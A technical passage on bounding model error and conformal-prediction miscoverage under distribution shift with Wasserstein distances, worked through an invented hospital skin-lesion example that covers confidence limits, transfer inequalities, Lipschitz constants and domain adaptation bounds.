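The effect is much larger with many features. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over a 20-dimensional ball of diameter 1. Balls of radius 0.33 around each of 2,000 validation inputs would together fill less than half of its volume, so a new input from the same distribution is more likely than not to lie further than 0.33 from every validation input. Any plan has to move the mass of such an input at least that far, so the average distance between the two samples is above 0.16 even without any shift. *Concentration of the missing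 mass in metric spaces* (2022) uses the same reasoning to derive a lower bound on the distance between a sample and its own distribution.

The hospital's measured distance of 0.05 is well below 0.16, so its features must be much more concentrated than features spread evenly over 20 dimensions.

### How the distance depends on sample size and dimension

*Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures* (Weed and Bach, 2017) summarises Richard Dudley's 1968 result on how fast a sample approaches its own distribution. If a distribution has a density on a bounded region with d dimensions, where d is greater than two, the expected W1 distance between the distribution and a sample of size n shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/d). Halving the distance therefore takes 2^d times as much data, which is eight times as much in three dimensions and about a million times as much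 in 20. Weed and Bach show that choosing the n points carefully instead of at random would not improve the rate.

Fournier and Guillin later proved bounds of this kind for unbounded distributions. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (2026) quotes a version with explicit constants. In three or more dimensions, the expected distance is at most 20 × d × M × n^(−1/d), where M depends on the third moment of the distribution. With 20 dimensions and 2,000 inputs, the bound is about 270 × M. The hospital already knows that W1 cannot exceed 1, so the bound is useless unless M is below about 1/270.

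The relevant dimension is the intrinsic dimension of the data, which can be much smaller than the number of features. Weed and Bach define it using the number of small balls needed to cover most of the mass. If halving the size of the balls multiplies their number by 2^d, the dimension is d. If the hospital's 512 features always lie close to a curved five-dimensional surface, halving the distance takes about 32 times as much data, at least until the sample is large enough to reveal the small deviations from the surface.

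When data are clustered, the distance between a sample and its distribution can shrink even faster at first. For inputs in k clusters of radius r, Weed and Bach prove that the expected distance is at most 12√(k/n) for sample sizes n up to k/(2r)². This bound does not depend on the dimension, but with ten clusters of radius 0.02 and 2,000 inputs it is still 0.85, which is too large to be of much practical use.

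The analyst can instead measure how fast the distance falls as the samples grow. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation Using Wasserstein Distances* (2021) uses the fact that the distance between two samples from one distribution also shrinks as n^(−1/d). Suppose two separate groups of 500 validation photographs are 0.060 apart, and two groups of 1,000 are 0.050 apart. Doubling the data has divided the distance by 1.2, which gives an intrinsic dimension of ln(2)/ln(1.2), or about 3.8. At this rate, two groups of 2,000 would be about 0.042 apart even without any shift.

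### The permutation baseline

A permutation test shows directly how much of the measured 0.05 could be due to chance:

1. Pool the 4,000 feature vectors.
2. Shuffle them and split them into two groups of 2,000, ignoring which ones came from validation.
3. Compute the W1 distance between the two groups.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 999 distances, and rank the measured distance among them.

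If P and Q are equal and the inputs are independent, the real split is one more random split. The measured distance is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks, by the same argument as in split conformal prediction. Suppose the 999 distances average 0.042 and the largest is 0.046. The measured distance of 0.05 ranks highest, which would happen only one time in a thousand without shift. The analyst can conclude that the inputs have shifted.

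The ranking argument works for any distance, so the analyst can use a sliced or debiased distance to save time, provided that every split uses the same one. The argument fails if some patients have several photographs, because the shuffle would separate photographs of the same patient.

If the measured distance had been 0.042, the test would not have detected a shift, but this would not show that P and Q are equal. *Concentration of the bootstrap empirical process, with applications to statistical inference* (2026) proves that the permutation test with W1 reliably detects a shift once the true distance exceeds a certain size. When the data have many dimensions, this size shrinks slowly in the worst case as the samples grow. For a safety claim, the analyst needs to know how large the shift could be, which a permutation test doesn't show.

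### Deriving the upper confidence limit

The upper confidence limit holds because the average sample distance is at least as large as the true distance, and any single sample distance is unlikely to fall far below the average.

The proof that the average is large enough uses the dual form of W1, the largest difference in expected value over all functions with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Let P_n be the distribution that gives equal weight to each validation input in the sample, and Q_m the same for deployment. Now fix one such function f. The W1 distance between the samples is at least the difference between the two sample means of f. Averaged over many possible samples, the difference between the sample means equals the difference between the true means. Therefore

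$$\mathbb E\left[W_1(P_n,Q_m)\right]\ \ge\ \mathbb E_P[f]-\mathbb E_Q[f].$$

This holds for every such f, and the largest value of the right-hand side is W1(P, Q), so the expected sample distance is at least W1(P, Q). The sample distance is larger on average because the best f for a given pair of samples also fits the chance differences between them.

For the second fact, suppose that no two inputs can be further than D apart. Replacing one validation photograph moves 1/n of the mass by at most D, so it changes the sample distance by at most D/n. Replacing one deployment photograph changes it by at most D/m. McDiarmid's inequality, which *Distance-Matrix Wasserstein Statistics for Scalable Gromov--Wasserstein Learning* (2026) states in its two-sided form, applies to any function of independent variables that changes by a limited amount when one variable changes. In its one-sided form it gives

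$$\Pr\left\{W_1(P_n,Q_m)\le\mathbb E[W_1(P_n,Q_m)]-t\right\}\le\exp\left(-\frac{2t^2}{D^2(1/n+1/m)}\right).$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for t gives the margin. With a probability of at least 1 − δ,

$$W_1(P,Q)\ \le\ W_1(P_n,Q_m)+D\sqrt{\frac12\left(\frac1n+\frac1m\right)\ln\frac1\delta}.$$

In the running example, D is 1, both samples contain 2,000 photographs and δ is 0.05. The margin is the square root of 0.0005 × 2.996, or about 0.039. Adding this to the measured distance of 0.05 gives a 95% upper confidence limit of about 0.089, which goes into the bound on miscoverage.

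A stricter confidence level increases the margin only slightly. At 99% the margin is 0.048 and the limit is 0.098. By comparison, confidence limits from Markov's inequality, which *$L^2$ over Wasserstein* (2026) also describes, would become five times as large if δ fell from 5% to 1%. The size of the smaller sample affects the margin more than the confidence level does. With only 200 deployment photographs, the margin would be 0.091.

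### What the limit assumes, and how tight it is

The formula does not contain the dimension, so the limit is as valid for 512 features as for one. But high dimension makes the limit looser by increasing the measured distance. In the 20-dimensional ball above, the limit would average more than 0.2 even with no shift.

The hospital faces a milder version of this problem. Even without shift, the analyst would measure a distance of about 0.042 and report a limit of about 0.081, because the samples are too small to support a much lower limit, whatever the true distance. With 8,000 photographs in each sample, the expected distance without shift would fall to about 0.029 and the margin to 0.019, so the limit could be about 0.048. An analyst can make this calculation from validation data alone, before deciding how many deployment photographs to collect.

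The value of D has to come from the design of the system, as it does for the hospital's projected features. The largest distance in the samples is not a safe substitute, because a rare input could lie much further away. If the features have no fixed limit, *Convergence and Concentration of Empirical Measures under Wasserstein Distance* (2018) gives a version of McDiarmid's inequality that allows unbounded changes. The user then has to supply two constants that describe how large the changes tend to be, and both depend on the unknown distributions.

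The inputs also have to be independent. The 5% applies to a single planned comparison, so an analyst who checks live data every week needs to correct for the repeated comparisons.

The same method fails for W-infinity. Replacing one photograph can change W-infinity by as much as D, however large the sample, so McDiarmid's inequality gives no useful margin. A rare group of inputs that appears in neither sample can also make the true W-infinity as large as D. *Finite-sample bounds for regularized optimal transport* (2026) quotes a rate of (log(n)/n)^(1/d) in more than two dimensions for the W-infinity distance between a sample and its distribution. The theorem assumes that the distribution has a density, and it doesn't give values for its constants.

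### Why the analyst should not subtract the baseline

The guarantee depends on the upward bias in the estimated distance of 0.05. The permutation test gave an average distance of 0.042 without shift, and subtracting this to report a true distance of 0.008 would remove that bias.

Papp and Sherlock analyse a similar subtraction, in which the baseline is the distance between two independent samples from the same distribution. They prove that, for W2, the expected difference is never larger than the true distance, and the same proof works for W1. Subtracting the baseline therefore gives a lower bound on average, but a safety claim needs an upper bound.

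Subtracting the baseline can give a negative estimate even when the shift is very large. Suppose the validation features are spread evenly over the surface of a 512-dimensional ball of diameter 1, and a faulty camera places every deployment input at its centre. Every validation point is 0.5 from the centre, so the true W1 and the measured W1 are both 0.5. The baseline, which is the W1 between two validation samples of 2,000, would be more than 0.6, because random points on such a surface are almost never close together. Subtracting it from 0.5 gives a negative number.

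Papp and Sherlock give a condition under which subtracting the baseline gives, on average, an upper bound on the squared W2 distance. One distribution must be more spread out than the other, meaning that the best transport map from the wider to the narrower never moves two points further apart. The baseline must come from the narrower distribution. They call the condition on spread a strong assumption and expect that users typically won't be able to verify it. In their counterexample, neither of two normal distributions in the plane is wider in every direction, and the squared distance between them is about 0.42. With one draw per sample, subtracting the baseline gives 0.25 on average if the baseline comes from one distribution and −0.25 if it comes from the other.

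A report can still give the difference as a rough indication of how much of the measured distance is due to shift, as long as the bound uses the limit of 0.089.

### Other confidence intervals for transport distances

Much of the literature uses a harder method than the one above. In the paper with the square-root bound, Xu and colleagues measure the distance between two samples of scores and allow for each sample's distance from its own distribution. They bound each of these sample-to-distribution distances by C × n^(−1/s), where s is any number above the intrinsic dimension. They prove that a suitable constant C exists but do not give its value, so a user cannot compute the bound. In the 2026 paper on normalizing flows, Xu and colleagues apply the same approach to inputs and labels together.

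Distributionally robust optimisation has a similar problem. It protects a model against every distribution within a chosen radius of the sample, so the radius must be large enough to include the true distribution. Iutzeler and Mazoyer (2025), in *Risk-controlling Prediction with Distributionally Robust Optimization*, take the radius from Fournier and Guillin's theorem, whose constants depend on the dimension and on moments of the unknown distribution. Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, also conclude that a certified radius depends on properties of the unknown distribution. The hospital's analyst avoids this difficulty because the bound on miscoverage needs only a limit on the distance between P and Q, and doesn't require either sample to be close to its own distribution.

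*Efficient Distribution Learning with Error Bounds in Wasserstein Distance* (Figueiredo, Adams and Laurenti, 2026) gives a practical way to bound the distance between a sample and the distribution it came from. The method divides the input space into regions and represents each region by one point. It then computes a confidence interval for the probability that an input falls in each region. An optimisation programme finds an upper bound on the distance between the sample, as represented by these points, and any distribution that fits the intervals. On a physics dataset with 50 features, the method gave a W2 bound of 0.5 with 100 points, while existing methods gave more than 11 with over 100,000 samples.

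This is a large improvement for problems with a single distribution. But to compare P with Q, the analyst would have to add one such bound for each sample to the distance between the simplified samples. Both bounds include the width of the regions, so the total would usually be larger than the limit from McDiarmid's inequality.

Approximate intervals can be much narrower. *Statistical Inference for Generative Model Comparison* (2025) points out that the central limit theorem for the squared W2 distance describes how the sample distance varies around its own expected value, which is larger than the true distance. A two-sided interval may therefore miss the true distance. An upper limit still works, because a number that exceeds the expected sample distance also exceeds the true distance.

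An analyst could use this fact by estimating the standard error with the jackknife, which recomputes the distance with one input left out at a time. Papp and Sherlock give a fast algorithm for this. If the standard error were 0.002 and the normal approximation held for W1, the 95% limit would be about 0.053 instead of 0.089. But the theorem that Papp and Sherlock use concerns squared W2 and assumes that each distribution has connected support, which ten separate clusters of diagnoses would violate. The theorem also gives no usable interval when P and Q are equal. The analyst could therefore report 0.053 as an estimate, but without the guarantee that 0.089 has.

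The bootstrap, which draws new samples with replacement from the old ones, needs similar care. *Central Limit Theorems for Optimal Transport Functionals* (2026) proves that it gives correct intervals in large samples for certain quantities computed from optimal transport, under conditions on the dimension. Outside those conditions, the upward bias is a problem again, because the distance between two resampled datasets is on average at least as large as the distance between the original samples. The usual interval lowers its limit to correct for this excess, so in high dimensions the analyst would subtract a baseline without intending to.

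## From an input distance to a bound on the error rate

The hospital's analyst has a 95% upper confidence limit of 0.089 on the W1 distance between validation and deployment inputs. How much a shift of that size can raise the error rate depends on how steeply the chance of an error changes as the input changes. The argument is simplest for a classifier that returns a single label, because prediction sets also involve a threshold.

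### Duality and the transfer inequality

The dual form of W1, which the proof of the confidence limit used, comes from a theorem called Kantorovich-Rubinstein duality:

$$W_1(P,Q)=\sup_{\mathrm{Lip}(\varphi)\le 1}\left(\mathbb E_Q[\varphi]-\mathbb E_P[\varphi]\right).$$

In the income example, the best function φ is income itself, because its average rises by exactly W1. According to *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019), Kantorovich and Rubinstein first proved the result for compactly supported distributions. This case covers the hospital's features, which lie in a ball of diameter 1.

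A bound on risk needs only the easier half of the theorem. *Experimental Site Selection under Directional Distribution Shifts* (2025) has a short proof. Take any function g with Lipschitz constant L and any transport plan π that moves mass from x to x′. Then

$$\left|\mathbb E_Q[g]-\mathbb E_P[g]\right|=\left|\int\left(g(x')-g(x)\right)d\pi\right|\le L\int c(x,x')\,d\pi.$$

The equality holds because x follows P and x′ follows Q. The inequality holds because g changes by at most L per unit of distance. Both hold for every plan, including the one that minimises the average distance between x and x′, and that minimum is W1.

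To apply this to errors, let ℓ(f(x), y) be the loss, a number between 0 and 1, when the model f receives input x and the true label is y. The conditional risk is the average loss at a given input:

$$g(x)=\sum_y p(y\mid x)\,\ell(f(x),y).$$

The validation risk R_P is the average of g over validation inputs. Under pure covariate shift, the deployment risk R_Q is the average of the same g over deployment inputs, so

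$$R_Q\le R_P+\mathrm{Lip}(g)\,W_1(P,Q).$$

If the Lipschitz constant of g were 2, the hospital's risk could rise by at most 2 × 0.089, or 17.8 percentage points.

The function g depends on the label probabilities as well as on the model. Inspecting the model doesn't reveal the label probabilities, which depend on patients and their diseases. Even a constant model can have a conditional risk that changes sharply.

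### A bound that leaves out the labels

Gokavarapu and colleagues try to avoid this dependence. Let L_f be the most that the model's output can change per unit change in its input, and L_ℓ the most that the loss can change per unit change in that output. They claim in Lemma 3.8 that, under covariate shift, the Lipschitz constant of g is at most L_ℓ × L_f. If this were true, a developer could compute the bound without knowing anything about how the labels vary.

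A constant model is a counterexample to the lemma. Suppose that skin lesions under 6 mm are always benign (label 0) and larger ones always malignant (label 1), and that a model outputs 0 for every lesion. The loss is the absolute difference between the output and the label. All validation lesions measure 5 mm and all deployment lesions 7 mm, so W1 is 2 mm. This is a pure covariate shift, because the relationship between size and label stays the same. The model's output never changes, so L_f is zero, and the lemma limits the deployment risk to 0 + 2 × 0 = 0. But the model is right about every validation lesion and wrong about every deployment lesion, so its risk rises from 0 to 1. If the lesions measured 5.99 and 6.01 mm instead, W1 would be only 0.02 mm and the risk would still rise from 0 to 1.

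If the validation data contain no 7 mm lesions, the label probabilities at 7 mm are undefined. They are defined at both sizes if 1% of validation lesions measure 7 mm and 1% of deployment lesions measure 5 mm. The risk then rises from 1% in validation to 99% in deployment, while the lemma still limits it to 1%.

The first line of the proof compares the losses of g(x) and g(x′) but mistakenly averages both over the labels at x. The second average should use the label probabilities at x′. In late February 2026, the only listed version of Gokavarapu and colleagues' paper, dated 6 February, contained this faulty proof. The paper's main theorem on risk under shift and its version for additive models both rely on the lemma.

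Gokavarapu and colleagues discuss how a small W1 can be misleading. The label probabilities change in their counterexample, and they conclude that relying on W1 requires covariate shift and a certified limit on the model's sensitivity. The lesion example meets both conditions, the second because a constant model has zero sensitivity.

### Adding the labels back

The repair is to split the change in conditional risk into a part due to the model and a part due to the labels:

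$$g(x)-g(x')=\sum_y p(y\mid x)\left[\ell(f(x),y)-\ell(f(x'),y)\right]+\sum_y\left[p(y\mid x)-p(y\mid x')\right]\ell(f(x'),y).$$

The first sum is at most L_ℓ × L_f times the distance between x and x′. The second is at most the total variation between the label probabilities at x and at x′, because the loss lies between 0 and 1. Let L_η be the largest value of this total variation per unit of distance. Then

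$$R_Q\le R_P+\left(L_\ell L_f+L_\eta\right)W_1(P,Q).$$

In the lesion example, the label probabilities jump at 6 mm, so L_η is infinite and the bound is rightly vacuous. If the probability of malignancy instead rose linearly from 0 at 5 mm to 1 at 7 mm, L_η would be 0.5 per millimetre and the bound would be 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1, which equals the true risk.

Estimating L_η requires labels, and even with labels we can only find a lower bound. If two clusters of validation photographs are 0.5 apart, and each has a near-certain diagnosis that differs from the other's, L_η is at least about 2. But the diagnosis probabilities could jump between neighbouring photographs, so an upper bound has to come from medical knowledge or a smoothness assumption.

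Validation labels can also miss the relevant change. In the original lesion example, every validation label is 0, so an analyst who estimated L_η from these labels would get zero and arrive at the same false bound. Labels near the deployment inputs would reveal the problem, but a hospital with a representative sample of such labels could estimate the error rate directly.

The constants of the model and the loss are enough for a bound when each input keeps its label as it moves. If a new lamp makes every photograph slightly darker, for example, the diagnoses stay the same, so the second sum does not arise. *Aggregating From Multiple Target-Shifted Sources* (2021) proves a bound of this kind. The bound multiplies L_ℓ × L_f by the average W1 distance within each class, and reweights the validation risk to match the class proportions in deployment. Both the proportions and the distances within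 classes depend on deployment labels. Without labels, an analyst would have to argue from the cause of the shift that the photographs kept their diagnoses, and that the smallest average distance over all transport plans between the inputs equals the average distance the photographs really moved.

### Moving labelled cases

Another valid approach lets the label move too. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) assumes that the loss is Lipschitz in the whole data point z, which here is the pair (x, y), and multiplies the Lipschitz constant by the W1 distance between the distributions of z. The analyst has to choose how much distance a change of label adds. If it adds as much as moving a lesion by c millimetres, the labelled distance in the lesion example is 2 + c. The loss changes by 1 when the label changes, so its Lipschitz constant is 1/c and the bound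 is (2 + c)/c, which is above the true risk of 1 for every c. However, a hospital without deployment labels can measure only the input distance of 2.

Under covariate shift, the labelled distance is at most (1 + c × L_η) times the W1 distance between inputs. Setting c to 1/(L_ℓ × L_f) recovers the repaired inequality.

Distributionally robust optimisation uses the labelled version of the inequality to train models for the worst case within a radius ρ of the data. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression* (2025) proves that this worst case exceeds the ordinary risk by at most ρ times the Lipschitz constant of the loss, and by exactly that amount under certain conditions. One condition is that the loss keeps rising at its steepest rate far from the data. An adversary can then use the whole radius to move a small share s of the mass a distance ρ/s in the steepest direction,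 which raises the average loss by almost the full amount. The hospital's loss cannot exceed 1, so it does not meet this condition, and the true worst case may be milder than the bound.

### Why the error rate needs a margin

The error rate is the average of the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a correct one. This loss has no Lipschitz constant. Suppose a classifier calls lesions malignant above 5.9 mm, although all lesions below 6 mm are benign. Its conditional risk is 0 just below 5.9 mm and 1 just above, so an arbitrarily small difference in lesion size can change the risk by 1.

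The jump disappears if the two labels are equally likely wherever the classifier switches between them, because the chance of an error is then the same on both sides. A classifier that always picks the most probable label has this property, and its conditional risk has a Lipschitz constant of at most L_η. But a developer cannot show that a trained classifier picks the most probable label at every input.

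The usual solution is a loss that never falls below the 0-1 loss and changes gradually. The margin m is the model's output for the true label minus its highest output for any other label, so a wrong prediction has a margin of zero or less. The ramp loss with width γ is

$$\ell_\gamma(m)=\min\left\{1,\max\left\{0,1-\frac m\gamma\right\}\right\}.$$

It is 1 for every wrong prediction, 0 for a prediction that is right by at least γ, and in between for one that is barely right. With Euclidean distance between outputs, the margin changes by at most √2 per unit of output, so L_ℓ is √2/γ. The error rate in deployment is therefore at most

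$$R_P^\gamma+\left(\frac{\sqrt2\,L_f}{\gamma}+L_\eta\right)W_1(P,Q),$$

where the first term is the average ramp loss on validation data. Gokavarapu and colleagues use the hinge loss in their worked example, which is also at least as large as the 0-1 loss. It has no upper limit, however, so the L_η term above would have to grow with the largest possible loss.

The table continues the invented example with L_f = 5, L_η = 2 and an ordinary validation error of 8%. It sets the distance to its upper limit, 0.089.

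| Ramp width γ | Ramp loss on validation data | Largest rise, in percentage points | Bound on deployment error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9% | 144 | Vacuous |
| 1 | 11% | 81 | 92% |
| 2 | 19% | 49 | 68% |
| 3 | 33% | 39 | 72% |

A narrow ramp stays close to the error rate but is steep, and a wide ramp penalises many correct predictions. The validation loss is estimated from 2,000 photographs, so Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on the sampling error of an average, adds 3.3 points at 95% confidence after a correction for trying four widths. The best bound is therefore about 72%, and the chance that either the Hoeffding limit or the limit on W1 fails is at most 10%.

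So the analyst can prove only that a classifier with an 8% error rate in validation has an error rate of at most 72% in deployment. More data would lower this bound. With 8,000 photographs in each sample and an upper limit of 0.048, the bound at width 2 would be about 46% before the allowance for sampling error in the validation loss.

### Lipschitz constants of neural networks

L_f needs an upper limit that holds for every possible input. The hospital measures distance between the features that enter the last layer, so its L_f is the largest singular value of that layer's weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Standard software computes this exactly. With this choice of distance, L_η has to describe how the label probabilities vary with the features.

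For distances between raw images, the developer has to bound the Lipschitz constant of the whole network. The simplest method multiplies the largest singular values of all the layers. This is valid for ReLU networks because the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers by zero, never moves two numbers further apart. The resulting bound is often very loose. Suppose the first layer doubles one coordinate and halves another, and the second layer does the reverse. The product is 2 × 2 = 4, but the two layers together do not increase any distance. If each of 20 layers makes the bound 1.5 times too large, the final bound is more than 3,000 times too large.

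Shen, Qu and colleagues (2017), in *Wasserstein Distance Guided Representation Learning for Domain Adaptation*, argue that the constant "will not be too large" because developers usually regularise the weights. They don't prove this or give the constant a numerical value, which a bound on miscoverage or error needs.

Verification software can give tighter limits. It works out a range for each neuron over a region of inputs and replaces the ReLU function with straight lines above and below it. Gokavarapu and colleagues estimate that this takes as much computation as a few passes through the network. The resulting limit is sound, meaning it is never too low, but it can be higher than necessary. Finding the exact value may require checking every combination of active and inactive neurons, up to 2^s of them when the state of s neurons is uncertain. Their example network has 200 hidden neurons,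 so there could be up to 2^200, or about 10^60, combinations.

These limits have to apply to the network's slopes. Gokavarapu and colleagues also propose dividing the range of an output over a region by the radius of a ball inside the region (their Lemma 4.4). This fails because a function can have a small range and still be steep. For example, a network with two hidden neurons can stay at 0 on the first half of the interval from −1 to 1, rise to 0.01 over a distance of 0.0001, and stay there. The range divided by the radius is 0.01, but the slope on the rise is 100.

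The steepest slope found by testing many inputs may be lower than the network's true maximum slope. If a steep region contains one input in 10,000, a sample of 2,000 independent inputs has an 82% chance of missing it. Gokavarapu and colleagues use the same calculation to show that a failed search for adversarial examples does not prove a model robust.

Simpler models can have constants that anyone can check. In an additive model, the output is a sum of functions of single features. Gokavarapu and colleagues bound the model's constant by adding up the constants of these functions, but the largest one is enough when distance is the sum of the absolute changes in all features. With 20 features and a constant of 0.05 for each function, the bound is then 0.05 instead of 1.

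A developer can also make a model smoother by adding random noise to its inputs. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, 2022) shows that this can guarantee accuracy under bounded Wasserstein shifts. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in every feature, the probability of any given output changes by at most about 0.4/σ per unit of distance. For the hospital, σ = 0.01 gives a constant of 40, and 40 × 0.089 is far above 1. With σ = 0.1 the constant falls to 4, but in 512 dimensions the noise vector then has a typical length of 2.3, more than twice the diameter of the feature space. The noise does not smooth the label probabilities, so L_η stays in the bound unless the inputs keep their labels.

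### The joint error in domain adaptation

Domain adaptation is the study of how to make models trained on one distribution work on another. Its best-known bounds contain no L_η, but they have another term that depends on deployment labels.

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a class H of classifiers with two labels. Let ε_P(h) and ε_Q(h) be the error rates of a classifier h in validation and deployment. The joint error λ is the smallest value of ε_P(h) + ε_Q(h) that any single classifier in H achieves. Without sampling error, their bound is

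$$\varepsilon_Q(h)\le\varepsilon_P(h)+\tfrac12 d_{H\Delta H}(P,Q)+\lambda.$$

The middle term is the largest change, from P to Q, in how often two classifiers in H disagree. Disagreement between classifiers doesn't depend on true labels, so unlabelled inputs are enough to estimate it. The proof uses the triangle inequality to show that the error of h in deployment is at most its disagreement with the best joint classifier h* plus the error of h*.

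In the lesion example, λ depends on which classifiers H contains. If H contains only "always benign" and "always malignant", the two classifiers disagree on every input in both distributions, so the middle term is zero. Each is always right in one distribution and always wrong in the other, so λ is 1. If H also contains every rule of the form "malignant above t millimetres", the rule with t = 6 makes no errors, so λ is zero. But this rule agrees with "always benign" on every validation lesion and on no deployment lesion, so the middle term is 1. The bound is 1 in both cases, but with the smaller class it comes entirely from λ, which the hospital cannot measure.

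Ben-David and colleagues state that their bound is relative to the best joint classifier because they make no strong assumption about how the two distributions are related. The bound's sampling error is also large. For 2,000 inputs per sample and 95% confidence, their formula adds 0.40 even for single-threshold rules, and more than 8 for linear classifiers on 512 features. The middle term is usually too hard to compute exactly, and an imperfect search for the classifiers that disagree most underestimates it.

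Redko, Habrard and Sebban (2016), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation with Optimal Transport*, replace the middle term with W1. They measure distance in the feature space of a kernel and assume that the loss has a norm of at most 1 in that space, so no Lipschitz constant appears. They conclude that W1 gives tighter bounds than total variation, since W1 is at most the diameter times the total variation. This comparison leaves out the constant that multiplies W1, which is about 5.5 for the hospital at ramp width 2, so there W1 gives a smaller shift term only if it is less than about a fifth of the total variation.

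Their theorem, as stated, also requires more than a billion inputs, multiplied by a further constant, for five-dimensional inputs and 95% confidence. Redko and colleagues warn that reducing W1 by transforming the data does not make λ small. A transformation could move the positive validation cases onto negative deployment cases, which would bring W1 close to zero but make λ very large.

For models whose output has a Lipschitz constant of at most K, Shen and colleagues prove that

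$$\varepsilon_Q(h)\le\varepsilon_P(h)+2K\,W_1(P,Q)+\lambda.$$

The factor of 2 arises because the difference between two such models can change at a rate of up to 2K. The joint error λ remains in the bound even under covariate shift, since the proof already assumes that the same rule labels inputs in both distributions. In the lesion example, constant models have K = 0 and λ = 1, so the bound is 1. Allowing steeper models, up to K = 0.5 per millimetre, reduces λ to 1 − 2K but raises the transport term to 4K. The total is then 1 + 2K, which never falls below the true risk.

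In *Joint distribution optimal transportation for domain adaptation*, Courty, Habrard and colleagues (2017) compute W1 between labelled cases, using the model's predictions in place of the missing deployment labels. Their bound adds the joint error and a penalty for labels that change too steeply. The penalty grows with the share of matched pairs whose labels differ by more than a chosen slope s times the distance between their inputs.

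The same idea relaxes the transfer inequality. Suppose the conditional risk changes by more than s per unit of distance in at most a share φ of the pairs matched by the optimal transport plan. The risk can then rise by at most s × W1 + φ, because a change in risk never exceeds 1. For the hospital, s = 2 and φ = 3% limit the rise to 20.8 percentage points. This works even for the 0-1 loss, as long as few pairs lie on opposite sides of a jump. However, φ depends on the labels at deployment inputs, so the analyst must assume its value.

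*(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023) replaces the distance with a second classifier, the critic, trained to agree with the model on validation inputs and disagree with it on deployment inputs. The bound is the validation error plus the difference between the critic's disagreement rates with the model, deployment minus validation. It holds if the true labels do not produce a larger difference than the critic does. In the lesion example, a critic that can use any size threshold learns the 6 mm rule, and the bound is 1. A critic restricted to constant predictions gives a bound of zero, and the condition fails. The paper reports that the condition almost always holds in practice and describes earlier guaranteed bounds as vacuous. That is a good reason to try the method, but confirming the condition for a new hospital would require labels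 from that hospital.

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, also avoid distances, which they consider hard to compute. In their framework, an algorithm receives labelled training data and unlabelled test inputs, and either returns a classifier with low test error or rejects the data because it has detected a shift. Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift*, extend this to neural networks without assuming anything about the distribution of the test inputs. The guarantee covers only the classifier that the algorithm trains, so it does not apply to one the hospital has already bought.

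## From a distance to a bound on miscoverage

Miscoverage, like the error rate, is the average of a loss that jumps from 0 to 1. But for miscoverage the jump is at a known point, the score threshold τ, and we can count the cases near it using the labelled validation scores.

The coverage gap is the difference in height between the cumulative score curves F_P and F_Q at τ, while the W1 distance between the score distributions is the area between the curves. The analyst therefore has to use a bound on the area to bound the gap at τ.

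### From an area to a height

A tall gap can have a small area if it is narrow enough. For example, if every score moves from 0.61 to 0.63, all of them cross a threshold of 0.62 even though each moves by only 0.02. Limiting the density of the validation scores to at most C prevents this, because F_P then rises by at most C per unit of score.

Suppose coverage is lower in deployment by g. To the left of τ, F_P falls by at most C per unit, and F_Q is never higher than it is at τ. The curves therefore cannot meet until at least g/C to the left of τ, and the area between them contains a triangle with height g and base g/C. W1 is then at least g²/(2C), which gives

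$$\left|F_P(\tau)-F_Q(\tau)\right|\le\sqrt{2\,C\,W_1}.$$

If coverage is higher in deployment, the triangle lies to the right of τ and the bound is the same. This is the square-root bound of Xu and colleagues, who write L instead of C.

W-infinity gives a bound without a square root. If no score moves further than d, every score at or below τ − d stays at or below τ. Coverage in deployment is then at least F_P(τ − d), which is at most C × d below F_P(τ). *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) proves this bound.

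Correia and Louizos bound a different quantity, the total coverage gap, which is the average of the gap over all values of alpha from 0 to 1. The threshold equals each of the n validation scores for an equal share of this range. The average gap is therefore at most the average height between the curves at a randomly drawn validation score. That average is the integral of the height times the density of the scores, so it is at most C times the area between the curves, or C × W1.

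In one example, validation scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so C is 1 and the threshold for 90% coverage is 0.9. In deployment, every score between 0.8 and 0.9 rises to just above 0.9. A tenth of the scores move, by 0.05 on average and by 0.1 at most, so W1 is 0.005 and W-infinity is 0.1. Coverage falls from 90% to 80%.

| Quantity | Upper bound | Bound in the example | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
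| Gap at one fixed alpha | √(2 × C × W1) | 10 points | 10 points at alpha = 0.1 |
| Gap at one fixed alpha | C × W-infinity | 10 points | 10 points at alpha = 0.1 |
| Gap averaged over all alpha | C × W1 | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |

Correia and Louizos object that the square-root bound does not depend on alpha and is therefore loose for most target rates. They are right about any particular shift, because the bound has to hold at the worst threshold. But in the example, the threshold in use is the worst one, so C and W1 alone cannot give a smaller bound at alpha = 0.1.

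The square-root bound can also be weaker than one based on total variation. To argue for W1, Xu and colleagues compare two shifts away from evenly spread scores. Total variation is 0.05 for the first shift and 0.04 for the second, while W1 rises from 0.0025 to 0.0384. They conclude that total variation does not capture how far apart the curves are. For a single threshold, however, total variation gives the tighter bound. The largest gap at any threshold is 5 points for the first shift and 4 for the second, equal to the total variation in each case, while the square-root bound allows 7 and 28 points. The reason to use W1 is that analysts can estimate it from samples of inputs.

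All these bounds need a value of C that is not too low. Correia and Louizos suggest a kernel density estimate, which smooths the observed scores into a curve, but this estimate can flatten a narrow spike and is not guaranteed to lie above the true density. Only the density within g/C below the threshold matters for a loss of coverage, so a spike of scores near zero, which confident classifiers often produce, is harmless if the threshold is far above it.

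### Why an average over alpha does not certify a 90% set

A hospital that uses 90% prediction sets needs to know the coverage gap at alpha = 0.1. The total coverage gap is an average that also includes the gaps for 50% and 10% sets, which the hospital will never use. In the example above, the average gap was half a percentage point, but the gap at alpha = 0.1 was 10 percentage points.

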